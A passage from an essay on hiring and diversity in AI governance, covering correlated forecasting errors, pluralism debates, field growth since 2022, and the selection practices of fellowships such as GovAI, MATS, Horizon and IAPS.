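Twenty forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent forecasters (20 divided by 10.5). The correlation would be 0.5 if half the variation in each person's errors came from something they all shared, such as one influential report, and the other half from their own judgement.

| Correlation between errors | Independent forecasters that 20 are worth |
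|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

Hiring more people of the same kind barely helps. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a million forecasts is about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, five forecasters are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones.

The formula applies to a simple average of forecasts and assumes that every pair of forecasters has the same correlation. It also assumes that errors go in both directions over many questions. If everyone always expects AI five years too early, the average will also be five years too early, however many people contribute. The 0.5 figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation among AI governance researchers. Measuring it would take a long record of forecasts with known outcomes. The formula also doesn't apply to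 questions of value, such as how much future people matter, because it requires estimates that can turn out right or wrong.

Demographic variety does not necessarily make people's errors less correlated. A young woman from Nairobi and an old man from Oslo who both took their AI timelines from Cotra would make nearly the same errors, while two Oxford economists who worked from different data might not. New recruits help when they bring different evidence or methods, as Ding did by reading Chinese sources and a chip engineer might have done for export controls. Background can affect what evidence people have, so demographic variety overlaps with variety in evidence and methods, but an institute could improve one without the other.

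Cremer and Kemp made a bolder claim, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in theory and in simulations that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse one, even if its members are individually less accurate. Suppose two equally good experts have errors that correlate at 0.5. Averaging their forecasts leaves 75% of the error variance (the average squared error) of one expert alone. Replacing one of them with an outsider whose errors are unrelated to the other's improves the average if the outsider's error variance is less than double the expert's, and worsens it if the variance is more than double. A field can therefore benefit from including outsiders who are somewhat less accurate, but it still has to check that they know enough about the subject.

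### Did they agree on what to do?

Open Philanthropy commissioned the most direct survey of the field's opinions, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which ran in October and November 2022. Rethink Priorities invited 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. That is more than the 86 non-technical researchers in an estimate from that September, so the respondents probably included funders and others who didn't do this research full-time.

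Respondents answered questions about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe and when transformative AI would arrive. They also gave their "theory of victory", the main way they thought humanity might get through the development of such AI safely. They said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, and could suggest others. An intermediate goal is more specific than reducing the risk of an AI disaster but broader than a single project. The survey's example from global health was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines.

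Rethink Priorities shares a summary of the answers with people who request it and expects them to follow its policy on sharing it further. It said it expected to approve every request. The public page gives none of the results, so there is no public record of where the respondents agreed and where they differed. Organisations sometimes have good reasons to keep strategy private, but here the restriction covers the best evidence on whether people in the field think alike, as its critics claim.

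Rethink Priorities ran the survey because it thought a lack of "strategic clarity" was holding the field back, which suggests that the community had no agreed plan. But it selected people for their knowledge of the longtermist strand, and most of the questions assume that the field should be planning for transformative AI. A survey designed this way can find disagreement about means much more easily than disagreement about ends.

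Someone who worked on Rethink Priorities' list of AI governance goals later said that it was on the reading lists of two training programmes. One reader new to the field said the list had shown them how much there was to do, so it widened that person's range of options. But it also gave a new group of recruits the same list to start from. The list was already dated by then, because Rethink Priorities had surveyed people just before ChatGPT came out and governments became much more interested in AI.

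Later evidence is mixed. The near-unanimity that Schuett and colleagues found in 2023 could be a sign of conformity, but it could also reflect that many of the proposed safety practices were hard to object to. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews conducted from March 2023 to February 2024, found more disagreement. The interviewer asked people in AI safety for their own views, without deferring to others, and then asked what mistakes the community had made. Interviewees mentioned insularity and too little independent thought. Some blamed the community for encouraging a race to build AI, and some complained about misguided campaigning for a pause. People who had all absorbed the same opinion would not have given these answers, although the interviews covered AI safety as a whole and took place after the early period.

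### Pluralism and the case for a shared framework

In May 2023 FHI and CSER held a workshop on pluralism, and 18 attendees signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. Gideon Futerman of Oxford was its main author, and the signatories included Anders Sandberg of FHI and Matthijs Maas, by then at the Legal Priorities Project. They argued that the evidence about existential risk was too sparse to justify a single approach, so the field should pursue several. They thought disagreement could lead to ideas that nobody would have had alone, and that a broader group could form broader political coalitions. A few funders then held most of the power to support research, and the signatories wanted it spread across the community.

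The signatories considered several disciplines neglected, including political science, anthropology, sociology, archaeology and peace studies. GovAI already had plenty of political scientists, so AI governance was ahead of the wider field on this point. The signatories acknowledged that pluralism would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities.

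Futerman gave an example of how the lack of variety might have narrowed the field's thinking. In reply to a sceptical reader, he said that if researchers on geoengineering and AI had been talking to each other, the field would have considered a pause in AI development much earlier. This matches what Cremer and Kemp had noticed about Ord's recommendations. His claim is a guess, but a plausible one, because people who study geoengineering spend much of their time on whether the world should refuse to use a technology it could build.

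Some readers of the statement found it too vague to disagree with. One asked for a list of the approaches that deserved more attention and those that should stay on the margins. John Halstead, whose work on climate risk Cremer and Kemp had criticised, suspected that the signatories wanted left-wing diversity and would not welcome conservatives. Futerman denied this. Halstead's better argument was that if effective altruists came to think like everyone else, the world would lose a distinctive point of view, even though their own meetings would be more varied. He estimated that they make up less than 1% of the movements trying to do good.

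The early community's shared worldview has a good defence. People with more common priorities had reasons not to work on advanced AI, so it took a group with unusual values to start the field. A shared framework also helps a small team get work done. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued that scientists make steady progress once they stop debating foundations and work on detailed problems within a common theory. The nine people at the 2017 launch of Oxford's governance programme could hardly have checked each other's work if each had defined the problem differently.

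Both arguments hold only if researchers with rival frameworks could work elsewhere. In 2019, a researcher who thought advanced AI was dangerous but rejected longtermism or wanted to study how to halt development had few employers to choose from, and Open Philanthropy funded several of them. Halstead's point about variety between groups depends on there being other groups, and hardly any worked on this subject.

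## How has hiring changed since 2022?

In 2019, a researcher who disagreed with the early institutes had few other potential employers. By 2025 there were dozens, including government bodies that hadn't existed three years earlier. Much of the new demand for researchers followed the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after which ministers and company directors needed a view on advanced AI.

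Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The United States founded its own, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024 the European Commission opened an AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. AI companies needed policy staff to deal with officials at these bodies, and think tanks needed people who could advise those officials.

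The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed earlier in the same month. The collapse ended the FTX Future Fund, but the damage to effective altruism's reputation probably affected recruitment for longer. Ties to the movement had helped applicants before 2022, but afterwards they could embarrass an employer, especially in Washington. A year later, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) still introduced effective altruism to readers through FTX's disgraced founder. FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release came too close together for anyone to separate their effects, but ChatGPT would have drawn in outsiders even if FTX had survived.

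### How much the field grew

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) repeats the same author's September 2022 headcount with a longer list of organisations. It estimates that the number of people working in non-technical AI safety grew from about 100 in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, while the number in technical AI safety grew from 300 to 600. The author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at their websites and guessed how many staff worked on AI safety.

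A fivefold increase in three years is probably too high. Six institutions appear in both counts with non-technical staff:

| Institution | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 10 | 40 |
| CSET | 10 | 20 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 4 | 25 |
| CSER | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 10 |
| DeepMind | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 47 | 108 |

Together they slightly more than doubled. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre objected that perhaps only a quarter of its 25 people worked on the governance of transformative AI, which would reduce the 2025 total to about 89. New organisations explain much of the remaining growth, since 195 of the 489 people on the 2025 list worked at ones founded in 2023 or later. The definition may also have widened, as the list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, which are closer to AI ethics.

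The three government bodies account for 85 of the 489 people: 50 at the EU AI Office, 25 at the British institute and ten at CAISI. The British institute has another 50 on the technical list. These are an outsider's guesses and may be far from the official figures. The company counts are even less reliable. They put OpenAI and DeepMind at ten people each in both years and leave out Anthropic's policy staff, so they can't be used to measure how fast the company teams grew.

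Other readers thought the total was too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, pointed out that the method counts people at AI safety organisations but misses those doing similar work in ordinary university departments or at Chinese institutes. On Google Scholar, the number of researchers who label their work "AI governance" rose from 45 to over 300, though some of them may have done that work for years under another name.

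The AI governance field has probably at least doubled since 2022. The estimated long-run growth rate of about 30% a year would multiply it by 2.2 in three years. On that estimate, at least half of the people working in the field in 2025 joined after the early period ended.

### Student groups

Students can now enter the field without first encountering effective altruism. AI safety groups have grown alongside effective altruism groups at universities, and often displace them. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team started in 2022, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* credits it with the equivalent of five full-time researchers. Harvard's effective altruism group had been one of the most influential among the people Open Philanthropy surveyed in 2020, so this change reached one of the main places where people had entered the field through effective altruism.

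A student can join such a group out of worry about AI without first accepting longtermism, which should reduce selection by worldview. But students at universities without a group don't benefit, and a group that studies language models will attract computer scientists more easily than lawyers.

The AI safety groups may still teach the old ideas under a new name. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that effective altruists were smart to reach students early, because views formed at that age last a long time. If the AI safety groups assign the same few books, his objection to this early influence applies to them as well.

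### GovAI's fellowships

GovAI used to bring its fellows to Oxford but now takes them in London and Washington. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* paid $21,000 for three months in Washington. GovAI calls the programme bipartisan and wants fellows with different political backgrounds. It says its staff, affiliates and alumni have worked at the conservative Heritage Foundation as well as at CSET and RAND. The survey of effective altruists would suggest that only two or three of the field's 86 researchers in 2022 were right of centre. If so, GovAI could hardly have filled a balanced cohort from the places it used to recruit from.

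In its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, GovAI was especially interested in people from public policy, political science, engineering, computer science, economics, biosecurity, cybersecurity, China studies and risk management. The last four fields replaced history, sociology, philosophy and law, which GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025*, for London, had listed. The 2026 list mostly matches what hiring managers said in 2023 that they were short of. The 2026 fellowship had no degree requirement and welcomed promising undergraduates.

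Dropping philosophy from the subjects listed in GovAI's 2026 advert addresses the critics' complaint, but dropping law is odd because the field had so few lawyers. The subjects are only examples, and a lawyer who works on regulation could apply under public policy, but a law student skimming the advert would have less reason to think GovAI wanted her to apply.

In its 2025 advert, GovAI especially encouraged women, gender minorities and people of colour to apply. In its 2026 adverts, it welcomed "a wide range of backgrounds" without naming any group. GovAI may have wanted to avoid sending a political signal in Washington, but it changed the London adverts too.

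GovAI's London fellows no longer have to do research. Outside organisations propose the projects for the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, and in summer 2026 those organisations included the AI Security Institute. GovAI says the people the field most needs include operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals. The track can give a former civil servant a way into the field that doesn't depend on writing papers. It also introduces fellows to a government employer early on, much as the old summer fellowships introduced people to OpenAI or FHI.

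### Selection then and now

FHI's Research Scholars Programme has the best-documented selection process of the early schemes. The table compares it with GovAI's latest Washington round and with MATS, a mostly technical AI safety fellowship.

| Step | FHI scholars, from 2018 | GovAI in Washington, winter 2027 | MATS, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | CV, covering letter and research statement | Written application, then a 20-minute automated reasoning test | Written application, with a language model as first reader |
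| Sample of work | Trial task for the longlist | Paid remote test | Tests for some applicants, including a writing test for policy |
| Final choice | Interview | Interview | Mentors' rankings |
| Referees | Two names | Checks in the last round | Up to two, whose comments mentors could read |
| Shared goals | Visible in the research statement | "Serious interest" in a career on advanced AI | Score for ranking AI risks in the expected order |

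In the summer 2026 round, GovAI used a written application, an abstract reasoning test, interviews and reference checks. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* also lists a paid work test and possible background checks for some candidates.

Applicants from an unknown university get the same 20 minutes for the reasoning test as applicants from Oxford, and nobody needs the movement's vocabulary to pass it. The test should therefore reduce the advantage that FHI's research statement gave to insiders. But it doesn't measure whether an applicant understands how a ministry works, and because it comes early, a good regulator could be rejected before anyone has seen a sample of her work. The paid test is better at identifying such applicants, and the payment makes it easier for people to spare the time.

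Neither test changes who can apply. GovAI sponsors visas for fellows in London but not in Washington, where applicants must already have the right to work in the United States. The Washington programme can bring in Americans who have studied China, but not Chinese scholars who would need a visa.

### What MATS learned about its own choices

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Completed applications rose from 1,184 for its sixth round to 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the 2026 applicants, about 26%, said they had applied before.

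MATS used to select people through what it called a "chain of trust", in which advisers chose the mentors and the mentors chose the scholars. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, mentors' teams reviewed their own applicants in the seventh and eighth rounds, MATS added some central review in the ninth, and it made the review fully central in the tenth. The new process was also partly blinded, so reviewers didn't see everything about each applicant.

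According to MATS (2026), a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, then scored the rest against written criteria. On the main technical track, about 600 people reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers.

At FHI in 2020, colleagues spent 40 to 60 hours reading about 300 applications. At that rate, reading 2,200 applications would take roughly 290 to 440 hours, which helps explain why MATS automated the first reading. A model applies the same criteria to everyone, which should correct for mentors who quickly pass over applicants they don't know. But if it scores ten years in a trade ministry too low, it will do so for every applicant with that experience, whereas a human reader with the same blind spot would affect only a few. The analysis also found that applicants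 whose text looked AI-written did worse, and recommended a clearer rule about using AI.

Mentors still made the final choice after central review, and they could read the references. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the others. Real differences in experience could explain much of that gap. Among finalists on the technical track, having such a referee predicted success only slightly better than chance. The gap was smaller for referees from government or policy organisations (12.2% compared with 8.3%), but only 147 applicants had one.

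MATS also tested whether applicants wanted to work on AI safety "for the right reasons". Applicants ordered a set of AI risks and received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their order matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. People who know the field well probably score higher and also write better applications, so the score doesn't explain the whole difference.

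A programme that exists to reduce certain risks may reasonably ask applicants what they think of those risks, but this is a more exact test of agreement than any FHI is known to have used. An expert on automated welfare decisions could defend a different ranking of the risks and lose points for it. However, the number of AI safety courses and programmes applicants had taken part in barely predicted success, which is evidence against the idea that people get in simply by completing every step of the pipeline.

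The governance tracks drew 584 of the 2,203 applicants in the analysis, including 445 for policy and strategy, of whom mentors ranked 30. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* explains that policy applicants received marks for research skills and analytical communication, while technical applicants received marks for programming and mathematics. Mentors ranked none of the 91 people in the policy review who had low marks for research skills. That is sensible for a research fellowship, but it also means that a former official who had never done research would have struggled to get in, even if she wrote well.

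There isn't yet much evidence that the new process chooses better people. Across four earlier MATS rounds with different procedures, mentors' average rating of their scholars stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and there were no ratings yet for 2026. Applications explained only 8% to 34% of the differences between scholars' ratings, depending on the round. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in, but in three rounds they didn't predict how mentors later rated the scholars. The test may still have kept out people who would have done badly, but this is hard to check because mentors couldn't rate the applicants MATS rejected. GovAI would have the same problem checking its reasoning test.

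### The Horizon fellowship

Remco Zwetsloot, who wrote GovAI's 2018 syllabus on AI and international security, later helped launch CSET and recruit its staff. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that technical experts with no policy experience were risky to hire, so it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He thought this was a loss to government, and co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service to give technical experts a way into policy work.

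Horizon's fellows start with about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, on who makes policy and how to write for them. They then talk to congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. If a fellow and an office choose each other, the fellow works there full-time for one or two years while Horizon pays. Some move on to permanent jobs. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, hired its Horizon AI fellow full-time.

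Horizon fellows leave with the government experience that AI governance employers had found hard to recruit. But Horizon mainly teaches policy to people who know technology, and it was not designed to attract former regulators. Fellows who spend a year in a senator's office also learn more about passing laws than about enforcing them.

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI companies. Critics feared that the fellows would turn lawmakers' attention from present harms, such as bias, to speculative ones. Tim Stretton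 of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder had policy interests.

Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship didn't pursue particular policies, that fellows held varied views on existential risk, and that Horizon didn't send them to particular offices. He also said Horizon didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even when it was incubating the programme.

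The denial about screening is hard to reconcile with how Open Philanthropy first advertised the fellowship. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said the programme would look at applicants who shared its own interest in global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. It also said that it welcomed ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Both statements could be true, because someone can be interested in a risk without believing it is likely. But people who didn't share those interests had less reason to apply, so Horizon wouldn't have needed to screen them out. The wording had disappeared from Horizon's page about the fellowship by the time Politico checked.

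Politico's headline about advisers who "took over Washington" overstated what a dozen or so junior people could do. Still, the placements were well chosen, and a single adviser who understands AI can have a lot of influence in an office where nobody else does. Fortune (2023) went further in its summary and called the influence covert. Horizon listed its fellows and their hosts on its website, so "covert" seems too strong for the placements themselves. A former congressman made the fairer complaint to Politico that the programme's ties to its backers should have been fully disclosed.

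### Effective altruism as a political liability

The 2023 critics mostly worried about discrimination, privacy and the power of big companies. Conservatives have attacked the same people for different reasons, so critics could now see a junior Horizon fellow as serving either the technology industry or the Democrats. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated Stretton's objection to Horizon and tied the network to the Biden administration's AI policy. It also noted that Jason Matheny, who ran CSET and then RAND, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

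Such attacks give employers a reason to show that they hire from both parties. GovAI's emphasis on bipartisanship and its mention of the Heritage Foundation are consistent with that motive. But any institute that wanted Republican officials to read its work would have reason to do the same, so the attacks may not have caused the change. Horizon was still recruiting for federal agencies and Congress in 2026 despite the criticism.

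The field also became harder to study once ties to effective altruism became a liability. Applicants had reason to leave those ties off their CVs, and employers to drop the movement's language. The number of declared effective altruists could therefore fall after 2022 even if the same kinds of people were getting the jobs.

### Is "professionalisation" the right word?

People outside effective altruism can now find these jobs more easily. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) promoted Horizon's 2027 cohort to current students and recent graduates, and Rutgers, another large public university, also carried an advert for the fellowship. Before 2022, the field's fellowships recruited much more from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum.

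Pay has also become competitive with other policy jobs. In 2023, most Horizon fellows received a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates received $70,000. The Rutgers advert lists salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience. Someone in mid-career could live on the upper part of that range, but few of the early fellowships could have paid that much. GovAI's Washington stipend is equivalent to $84,000 a year but lasts only three months. Its London stipend rose from £11,000 in 2025 to £12,000 in 2026.

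GovAI can sometimes adjust the London fellowship for senior candidates, and people who already work in government offices or think tanks in Washington may be able to do their fellowship part-time. This deals with one of the main obstacles for experienced officials, but GovAI decides case by case, so candidates have to ask what is possible.

All of this resembles professionalisation, but unlike established professions, AI governance has no qualification, such as a bar exam, that outsiders can earn and employers recognise. Employers still rely heavily on whether someone they trust has worked with the applicant.

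In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. His main finding was that they gave more weight to having worked with someone, or to a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. They learned little from ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Most of the interviews concerned technical work, and MATS runs a fellowship, so it stands to benefit from the conclusion that fellowships are a good way to assess people. But the early field hired in a similar way, and the finding suggests that employers have made the first stages of selection more formal while still hiring for permanent jobs largely on trust.

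The governance employers among them still complained that many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed, how Congress differed from the executive branch or how policy gets made, a gap others had described in 2023. These employers thought people could learn much of this only by working in government, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks.

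Junior applicants now have more places open to them, but less time and freedom once they get one. The five early programmes whose application figures are known had 62 places between them, and MATS alone made nearly twice that many offers in one round. FHI's research scholars were paid for two years to work out what interested them, whereas most newcomers now get about three months to produce something that will impress an employer. Organisations also say they have too few senior people to train beginners, so they prefer to hire people who need little supervision. They expect AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years, which would remove some of the simpler tasks on which beginners used to learn.

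Some of the employers Teichman interviewed thought three months was too short to tell whether a researcher could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. A student could do a trial over the summer, but a mid-career official might have to give up a secure job to do one.

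## Has the new hiring changed who is in the field?

A list of the people a fellowship accepted is better evidence of change than an advert describing the people it hopes to attract, but most programmes publish only a few success stories. One exception is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank that grew out of Rethink Priorities. Its *2025 AI Policy Fellows* and *2026 AI Policy Fellows* give short biographies of 55 people, none of whom appears in both years.

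### Fifty-five fellows

The table classifies each fellow by the subject of their highest degree, finished or in progress. If a biography names no degree subject, the table uses the topic of a doctorate, an academic post, or a profession such as lawyer or economist. If several subjects seem equal, it uses the first one listed. Software jobs don't count as training because people with many different degrees get them.

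Government work includes legislatures, diplomacy, the armed forces, internships and elected office. It excludes international organisations and outside projects for a government agency. The last row counts fellowships and courses on AI safety or the governance of advanced AI, including a few still under way, but excludes IAPS's own.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fellows | 27 | 28 | 55 |
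| Senior fellows | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Politics, international relations or public policy | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Other science, mathematics, engineering or health | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Computer or data science | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Law | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Philosophy | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Economics | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Subject unclear | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Had worked in government | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Had another fellowship or course on advanced AI | 6 | 6 | 12 |

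The biographies are short and the fellows probably wrote them, so the last two rows are minimums. Each subject count could be off by one or two. Jenny Wu, for example, has degrees in economics, political science and data science, and counts here as an economist. The table leaves out race, which the biographies don't state. The biographies use "he" for 35 fellows, "she" for 14 and no pronoun for the other six. By that count, about 29% of the 49 fellows with a stated pronoun are women, almost the same share as among the experts GovAI surveyed in 2023.

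Five of the 38 fellows whose subject is known are philosophers or economists, and nine studied either subject at some point, even as a minor. Politics and policy form the largest group, as they did among GovAI's founders, so these figures aren't clear evidence of change. Nearly half of the 38 trained in computing, science, mathematics, engineering or health, which fits employers' complaints in 2023 that they lacked technical people.

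Law is still thin, with four people in two years, although lawyers now have an institute of their own in LawAI.

Government experience has changed more. Eighteen of the 55 fellows had worked in government, and in 2026 the share was nearly half. Most of the increase came from IAPS doubling its senior places. Thirteen of the 15 senior fellows had worked in government, compared with five of the other 40. An institute that wants former officials apparently has to create mid-career posts.

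Some of these people have the skills that AI governance professionals said were missing in 2023. Yvette Bourcicot represented the United States in weapons negotiations at the United Nations and co-wrote the Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons. Gabriela Ramos led UNESCO's work on an AI ethics agreement that 194 countries adopted, so she also comes from the AI ethics side of the field. Robert Greer, a professor of public administration, studies how governments can carry out their policies better.

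At least 12 of the 18 had worked mainly in defence, security, diplomacy or foreign aid. None mentions a job at an agency that inspects companies or approves products, and CSET's first team had the same gap. Among the 18, Ben Carroll comes closest, having led work on AI regulation in a British ministry. Four had worked for USAID, the American aid agency that the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. Some of the new experience may therefore reflect who was looking for work that year, and such candidates could become scarce.

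The newer researchers seem to know more about other regions than the early community did. Calvin Duff spent two years learning Cantonese and written Chinese for the British Foreign Office, then used a GovAI fellowship to study how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on advanced AI. Jeffrey Ding did similar work in 2018. Several others work on China, but only Duff states how well he knows the language. Four fellows had worked on EU policy, two of them on the code of practice for general-purpose AI.

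Twelve fellows had taken part in another programme on advanced AI, most often GovAI's or MATS's. Including those who had worked for an organisation focused on AI safety or effective altruism, interned at an early institute such as CSET, or helped run a student AI safety group brings the total to 19, with 12 in 2025 and seven in 2026. So about two-thirds of the fellows list no earlier tie to the network, although some may have left ties out. No biography mentions effective altruism, even though two of the 2025 senior fellows had worked for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute or a foundation that supported its academics.

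The fellows are less varied in where they studied. Of the 34 who name a university, 13 attended Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, Yale or Princeton. Others attended schools such as the University of Louisville and the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

Fellows are also not permanent staff, so IAPS could take on a retired army officer for one fellowship and then hire a recent graduate from its usual circles. Because no early institute published a comparable list, the only baseline is a handful of founders whose backgrounds are partly unknown. The IAPS lists show that one well-connected institute now selects many people from outside the old recruitment pipeline, but they don't show how typical that institute is.

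### What other programmes publish

Other programmes mostly report what their fellows did afterwards. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* says the Cambridge fellowship has supported over 200 fellows, and names 27 who work on risks from advanced AI. Judging by the employers listed, 17 of them went to organisations that specialise in AI safety or governance or have long funded or studied it, including four at GovAI. Another four went to the British or American government's AI institute. ERA chose these 27 as examples, so they can't be taken as representative of the other 170 or more. The page doesn't break fellows down by subject, gender or country.

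Horizon, which places fellows in Washington policy jobs, is similar. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) quotes Horizon's review of 2025, which says its programmes helped over 150 people move into technology policy in three years. *Horizon Institute for Public Service* by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reports that every fellow had found a placement and that everyone who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. It was written when the programme was new, and it warns that it was too soon to judge the effect on careers. The call for applicants shared by Binghamton University says past fellows include engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors, but doesn't give the number of each.

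BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 5,000 people since 2022, but it doesn't seem to publish their backgrounds. Its courses are free and online, so they probably reach a wider public than any fellowship can, but that doesn't necessarily change who gets hired. The organisers of the 2022 technical course estimated that only about 20 of the 123 graduates who went on to work on AI safety wouldn't have done so without it.

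The fullest data come from the analysis of MATS, but most MATS applicants want to do technical work. Without similar figures for governance programmes, the optimistic case is hard to test. Each programme already has its fellows' CVs, and a table like the one above takes a day or so to compile. Data on gender, race and nationality are more sensitive in small cohorts because readers could identify individuals, but a programme could avoid that by combining several years.

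### The case that the field is still closed

Transformer, an online publication about AI, argued in its late 2025 essay on the insularity of AI safety that a small and homogeneous community was doing much of society's preparation for advanced AI. The essay's main example of overlapping careers was METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced models can do. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies, and it had hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another grant adviser. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano later headed safety at the US government's AI institute and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

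None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these ties in good faith, and many academics marry each other too. But ideally, people at a company, the non-profit that tests its models, that non-profit's funder and the government body overseeing the subject could criticise each other's organisations without risking a friendship or a future job.

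The essay also explains why employers keep hiring people they know. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for a small research team, said that strangers need vetting but acquaintances don't. Hiring acquaintances saves him time, but it means a capable stranger has to provide more evidence than a weaker candidate with the right friends. If many small teams recruit this way, advertising more widely will bring in more applicants without much changing who gets hired.

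Nearly all of this evidence concerns technical safety. The people quoted are mostly machine learning researchers, and the complaints are that safety researchers skip peer review and ignore work by academics who study language, and that too many of them work on the same method of examining models. Christiano's government post is relevant to governance, but it is one appointment. One reader who replied to Transformer doubted that the criticisms applied to governance research, or thought they applied much less. Another thought the essay was a few years out of date, because organisations now recruit outsiders deliberately and BlueDot pays for advertisements on LinkedIn. The IAPS lists partly support both replies, but neither reader offered figures, and one seems to be defending the field by listing its achievements.

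The argument about money applies more easily to governance. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to work on "navigating transformative AI". It is also Transformer's main funder, as the essay discloses. This is some evidence that the funder tolerates criticism, but also that even the field's critics can depend on its money. An institute can hire a lawyer, a diplomat and a marine and still risk losing its funding if it takes a position its only large donor dislikes.

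In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that people worried about extinction should work with those worried about jobs, surveillance and children. At a protest in San Francisco that March, its reporter saw between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One reporter's impression of one crowd of activists is poor evidence about who works at policy institutes.

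The field's makeup matters for governance if it affects whose problems get attention. Transformer lists graduates struggling to find work, women humiliated by faked sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi as people AI already affects who are hardly represented in the field. It cites a 2025 poll in which women were over twice as concerned about AI as men. The poll doesn't measure who works in AI governance, and the essay gives no staff counts. Still, none of the 55 IAPS fellows has a background like a content moderator's, and several have worked at technology companies as engineers, managers or strategists.

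One reader of Transformer objected that unemployment is a governance problem and not a safety problem, so unemployed people have no special claim to a place in AI safety. If so, governance institutes have more reason to hire people who know labour markets first-hand. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, made a more serious objection in the essay itself. He worried that a movement addressing everyone's concerns would end up dropping extinction risk, and that popular demands such as a halt to data centres don't always make good policy. His argument is about public campaigns, and a think tank can employ a trade unionist without giving her union's members control over its research.

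Other readers described what happened after outsiders joined the field. One wrote that people who don't accept the "doom thinking" are made to feel crazy or ostracised. Another said that newcomers take the courses, volunteer and finally get hired, only to find a culture hostile to outsiders. These comments are anonymous and name no employer, but they resemble the feedback from FHI's 2020 summer fellows. Lists of new recruits don't show whether outsiders stay. A programme could admit a varied cohort every year while the same kind of people stayed, and no governance institute is known to publish figures on how long staff from different backgrounds stay.

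### Barriers between disciplines

People from different disciplines may also join the same field without working together. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them to find out why so few researchers in these fields collect data directly from people, through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. Of the survey respondents, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 social science and the study of how people use technology, 25 governance (policy, law or economics), and 10 philosophy and ethics.

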